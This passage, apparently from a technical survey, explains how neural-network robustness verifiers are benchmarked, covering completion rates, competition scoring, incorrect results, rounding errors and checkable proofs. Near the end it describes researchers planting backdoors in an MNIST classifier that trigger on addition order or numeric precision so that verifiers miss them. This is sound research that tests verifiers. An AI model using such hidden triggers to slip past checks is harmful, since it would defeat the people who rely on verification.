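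A better verifier may be unable to certify any more images on a network trained with intervals. On the larger network that Balauca and colleagues trained this way for perturbations of 2/255, the verifier certified 45.36 per cent of images, exactly the share on which attacks failed. At the other extreme, every verifier might score near zero on the teachers trained by Melis and colleagues. Networks between these extremes show the differences between verifiers most clearly.

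The relaxation used to train a network can also favour one verifier over another. Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it because this usually gave the best result. A benchmark of interval-trained networks therefore overstates how well interval-based verifiers perform in general.

The fall in certified accuracy from 65 per cent at 2/255 to 36 per cent at 8/255 also reflects differences in training, because each radius has its own network. Kaulen and colleagues found that training IBP networks at a radius larger than the test radius raised certified accuracy at 8/255, so comparisons should state both radii.

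## How are completion rates measured, and what distorts them?

A verifier's completion rate depends on which verdicts count, which tasks the tester chose and how long the tool could run. Konstantin Kaulen's tests of networks trained for provable robustness show how much the first of these matters. In one test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a wide convolutional network at a radius of 2/255. Ladner and colleagues report that the network classified 85.37 per cent of the images correctly, and that the verifier proved robustness for 60.28 per cent and timed out on 14.33 per cent. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, the other 10.76 per cent had counterexamples. This one run gives five different rates:

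| What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs (certified accuracy) | All images | 60.3% |
| Proofs | Correctly classified images | 70.6% |
| Proofs | Correctly classified images without a known counterexample | 80.8% |
| Proofs and counterexamples | Correctly classified images | 83.2% |
| Everything except timeouts | All images | 85.7% |

### What the common measures leave out

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a network that misclassifies many images has low certified accuracy however good the verifier is. The share of tasks settled measures how often the verifier either proves or disproves robustness, so it can be high even for a network with no robustness.

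Instead of fixing the radius, a tester can search for each image's certified radius, the largest at which the verifier proves the image robust. The share of images proved robust at radius r is then the share whose certified radius is at least r, and the average certified radius is the area under the curve of that share plotted against r. Different curves can have the same average. Suppose one tool certifies four images up to radii of 1, 2, 2 and 7, and another certifies all four up to 3. Both average 3, but at r = 3 the first tool proves one image robust and the second proves all four.

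This equivalence assumes that a tool that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every smaller one. Time limits can make this assumption fail, but the tester can correct the results, because a proof for a large box also holds for every box inside it. Similarly, a counterexample at a small radius is a counterexample at every larger one.

Paulsen and Wang used the average bound from a single pass to separate the effects of NeuroDiff's two techniques. This average shows differences between methods even when neither proves any properties, but a method with a better average may prove fewer properties. For example, if a method's lower bounds on the margin are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5, it proves three properties with an average of −1.175, while a method whose four bounds are all −0.1 has a better average but proves none.

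Cactus plots show running time as well as the number of tasks settled. The tester sorts a tool's settled tasks from fastest to slowest and plots the time for the k-th task against k. A curve that extends further right means the tool settled more tasks, and a lower curve means it settled them faster. Start-up time can dominate the left-hand side of the plot. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales.

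A cactus plot also does not show whether two tools settled the same tasks. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, mostly with an hour per task. On 2,500 MNIST tasks, VeriNet settled 1,799 and nnenum 1,754. With half an hour each instead, the two together settled 1,817.

### When most settled tasks are counterexamples

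König tested 100 images per network at nine radii, from 0.004 to 0.04. The next table covers ReLU networks without max pooling at r = 0.012, about three grey levels. It gives the tasks that at least one of three verifiers running on GPUs settled.

| Dataset | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples | Share settled | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 92% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 95% | 4% |

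The CIFAR-10 tasks look slightly easier when measured by the share settled, although the tools proved almost none of them. Some of the counterexamples may be images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation, since König does not describe filtering these out.

The choice of measure also changes which tool comes first. These are the results for the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors, on the same tasks:

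| Verifier | MNIST, settled | MNIST, proved | CIFAR-10, settled | CIFAR-10, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
| BaB | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, nnenum settled the fewest tasks but produced the most proofs, so its ranking depends on whether all settled tasks or only proofs are counted. Rankings also change with the perturbation radius. On MNIST, Marabou was far behind most of the other four verifiers at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones.

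The competition's traffic-sign benchmark is an extreme case, in which α,β-CROWN reached a completion rate of 80 per cent with 36 counterexamples and no proofs. The benchmark tests three images on each of three networks at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, so its results could show how completion varies with radius. However, Ladner and colleagues list results by task number, not by radius. The total of 36 would fit a pattern in which all nine image-network pairs have counterexamples from radius 3 upwards and are unresolved at radius 1, but other patterns give the same total.

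### Fragile networks and weak verifiers

The share of images proved robust falls as the radius grows because fewer images remain robust and the verifier fails on more of those that do. In the earlier two-neuron network, the best linear bound stops proving the property at r = 0.80, but the property does not become false until r = 1.05, so failed proofs between those radii are due to the verifier rather than the network.

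For real networks, attacks help separate the two. Each counterexample shows that the network is not robust on one image, so the share of images that it classifies correctly and that survive all attacks is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. The gap between them is the share of images left undetermined, which for Kaulen's six networks are the timeouts. All figures are percentages.

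| Network and radius | Correct without perturbation | Counterexample | Timeout | True robust accuracy | Proved, of images without a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 10.92 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 10.76 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 20.36 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 21.82 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 | 96.3 |
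| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 11.04 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 | 92.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 9.53 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 | 87.6 |

At 2/255, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. The wide network may still be more robust, because the range of its possible robust accuracy extends two points higher. Its certified accuracy reflects how hard it is to verify as well as how robust it is.

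The wide CIFAR-10 networks also have far fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, so the share of images settled rises with the radius. This is mainly because a separate network is trained for each radius. Fewer images are left to time out at 8/255, but that explains only part of the drop, since the timeout rate among images without a counterexample also falls, from 19 per cent at 2/255 to 4 per cent at 8/255.

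An upper limit derived from attacks is too high when the attacks miss counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a competition benchmark of 60 tasks, hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 tasks, Vibecheck in 39 and PyRAT in 7. SuperSimple, which relies on the standard attack of repeatedly adjusting the input to lower the margin, found none. A tester using only that attack would have counted at least 45 false properties as verifier failures when they went unproved.

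### Time, memory and unsupported networks

Longer time limits often raise completion rates only slightly. König reran the comparison with the tools on graphics processors limited to a forty-seventh of their original time, about 77 seconds per task, so that their cloud cost matched that of the tools on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN's total on MNIST fell from 2,247 to 2,245. The largest drop on ReLU networks without max pooling was BaDNB's on CIFAR-10, from 2,332 to 2,217. Most of these tasks evidently take either seconds or more than an hour, so a tenfold longer limit may add few proofs.

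A verifier that runs out of memory on a task can still run out of time when given more memory. With 3 gigabytes, nnenum ran out of memory on all 746 of the MNIST tasks it failed to settle. With 30 gigabytes, it never ran out of memory, but it reached the time limit on 667 tasks.

Completion rates also depend on whether a tool can process the network at all. In König's tests on CIFAR-10, each of the five CPU-based tools stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 tasks, mostly because it could not handle the network's structure. Neurify settled 37 per cent of all tasks but 83 per cent of those it could process. The first figure is useful for choosing a tool, and the second for comparing bounding methods. König ran the tools through a common interface, DNNV, so some of the errors might not occur in the tools' standalone versions.

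König also left every tool on its default settings, as a newcomer probably would, whereas competition entrants can adapt their tools to each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2025 entrants had to finalise their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, so they could tune to a type of task but not to individual test cases.

The choice of networks and tools may affect how dominant one tool appears. König reanalysed the 2022 competition and found that α,β-CROWN almost always beat the other tools on graphics processors. In König's own tests, BaDNB settled 504 more CIFAR-10 tasks than α,β-CROWN. König attributes the different result mainly to the larger and more varied set of networks in these tests. But BaDNB did not enter the 2022 competition, so the two rankings do not compare the same tools.

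### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

Selecting 60 of Kaulen's 60,000 tasks for a competition benchmark sharply lowered α,β-CROWN's completion rate. For each network, Kaulen drew two tasks that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30 per cent of the benchmark but only 5 per cent of the original set. α,β-CROWN had settled 95 per cent of the tasks in the original run. In the competition, with an average of six minutes per task, it settled 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent.

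Neither figure is wrong. The benchmark is meant to distinguish between strong verifiers, and easy tasks would not do that. A tester could estimate the completion rate for the full set by weighting each group's rate by its share of that set. This is impossible when the selection removes a group altogether, as in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which leave out every image that plain CROWN can prove.

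The benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, excludes images that a method like CROWN could easily verify and images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Of the remaining 200 tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and ACT proved all 200. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but a false proof would probably go undetected because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples. Its designers warn that it may not reveal such soundness errors.

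The way tasks are selected can also favour one verdict. The benchmark of synthetic two-input networks sets its output limits by random sampling, which its designer says produces more tasks with counterexamples than without.

Adding up results across benchmarks creates another distortion, because the largest benchmark has the most weight. In 2026, 1,080 of the regular track's 3,373 tasks came from safeNLP, which checks small sentence classifiers. Bright got 937 of its 2,048 settled tasks from that benchmark. The set of benchmarks also changes from year to year, so a higher total does not necessarily mean that verifiers have improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress.

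### How the competition scores verdicts

A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each incorrect result. A timeout, an error or an "undetermined" verdict scores zero. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Since 2025, tools that finish within the time limit have earned no bonus for speed.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. This stops large benchmarks from dominating, but it gives individual tasks very unequal weight. A benchmark of 12 safety certificates for controllers counts as much as safeNLP, so one of its tasks is worth 90 safeNLP tasks. One tool's result can also lower the other tools' scores. On the vision transformers, ACT set the maximum with 200 proofs, so α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 for its 123 proofs.

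Penalties for incorrect results can outweigh a high completion rate. NeuralSAT settled 89 per cent of the safeNLP tasks, more than most entrants, but it also returned 86 incorrect results. It finished with −3,270 points and a benchmark score of zero.

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples with small numerical errors, so two opposite answers were sometimes both correct. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below zero, and the output's true maximum is −0.00005. One tool proves the property. Another returns the input that gives −0.00005, which counts as a violation if the organisers allow an error of 0.0001.

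In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. If its output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still got full points, but the counterexample could no longer be used to penalise a tool that had proved the property. König instead counted disagreements between tools as proofs, because some tools do not return counterexamples by default.

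### What the counts of incorrect results include

Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how many false proofs each tool produced. Agate's developer traced its poor results partly to a late bug, since fixed, that corrupted the counterexamples it returned.

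α,β-CROWN's single error was on a SoundnessBench task that no tool settled. A proof there would have incurred no penalty unless another tool had refuted it, so the error was presumably a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. NeuralSAT had eight errors on the same benchmark, all on tasks for which α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples. Those eight could be false proofs or faulty counterexamples.

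A tool with no recorded incorrect results may still be unsound. In 2026 the organisers penalised a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. They say they will explore scoring against known answers where these exist, but few benchmarks have them. One that does turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SuperSimple returned 14 incorrect results on it, and CORA returned one. SoundnessBench is a harder test because a verifier cannot rely on an ordinary attack to reveal that a property is false.

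### Rounding and the order of additions

Even a verifier without bugs usually analyses a mathematical model of the network rather than the program in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes a proof about a network in exact arithmetic from one about the network as it runs on a particular machine. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result.

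In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. The sum is 512 when a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. If it adds 2^53 before the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2^53 leaves 0.

DeepZ and ReluVal round their bounds outwards to allow for such errors, but this covers only the order of operations that the verifier itself follows. In the first order, no step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic gives [512, 512] and misses the possible result of 0. In the second order, it gives [0, 1024], which contains both results.

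Linear bounds and zonotopes improve on intervals by cancelling variables, but this sum has no variables to cancel. CROWN and DeepPoly therefore evaluate it with interval arithmetic in a single order. A zonotope allows slightly more room for rounding, but it also covers only one order. Szász and colleagues proved that both kinds of method can miss results that a machine might produce. Sorting the numbers by size does not always produce the worst case, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

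To test verifiers, researchers built detectors into an MNIST classifier, using sums whose results depend on the order of additions or the numerical precision. When a detector finds a particular order or precision, it switches on a backdoor that changes the network's answers and cuts its accuracy from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. One backdoor was active when a graphics processor processed images one at a time, but inactive when the same software processed them in batches of ten.

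Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten caught the easiest of three detectors for the order of additions. Four, which used DeepPoly, DeepZ and refined versions of the two, also caught a harder one, but the researchers attribute this to luck. None caught the hardest one or the detector for the number of digits.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and the hardest detector never triggered in the eight software and hardware settings that Szász and colleagues tried. In an ordinary network, the order of additions should matter mainly when the margin is very close to zero. Still, a proof doesn't automatically carry over to another machine, especially if someone else supplied the network. Bounds can be sound for a deployed network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order and the machine's rounding rules.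 Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding errors. Szász and colleagues do not provide a working verifier for either approach.

### Proofs that another program can check

The competition can check counterexamples but currently has to accept proofs without checking them. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers, published between 2022 and 2026, on verifiers that write out their proofs, and would eventually like to require all entrants to do so.

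For the earlier two-neuron network at r = 0.9, a written proof could be very short, containing only the two cases from the split on z₂ and the linear bound for each.

A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that each line bounds its ReLU, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the lines, so the checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

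Real proofs are longer, because a written proof would need a bound for each case that the search closed, and beta-CROWN needed more than 200,000 cases per task on average on one small CIFAR-10 network. A checked proof would rule out bugs in the verifier's search, but it would still apply only to the network in exact arithmetic unless the checker also modelled the machine that runs the network.

### What to report with a completion curve

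At each radius, four shares that add up to 100 per cent are enough to calculate every rate in this section's first table. For Kaulen's wide network at 2/255, they are 14.63 per cent misclassified, 10.76 per cent with counterexamples, 60.28 per cent proved and 14.33 per cent undetermined. Readers also need to know:

- whether every radius uses the same network and images, and the radius at which the network was trained
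- how the tester chose the tasks, including any filter based on an attack or an earlier verifier
- the time and memory limits, the hardware, and whether the settings were defaults or tuned to the tasks
- how many undetermined tasks were timeouts, and how many were errors or unsupported networks
- which attack searched for counterexamples, and for how long
- whether the proofs cover rounding, and if so, on which machine.

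A tester comparing two tools should also publish each tool's verdict on every task, so that readers can see whether the tools proved the same properties and check any new counterexample against earlier proofs.
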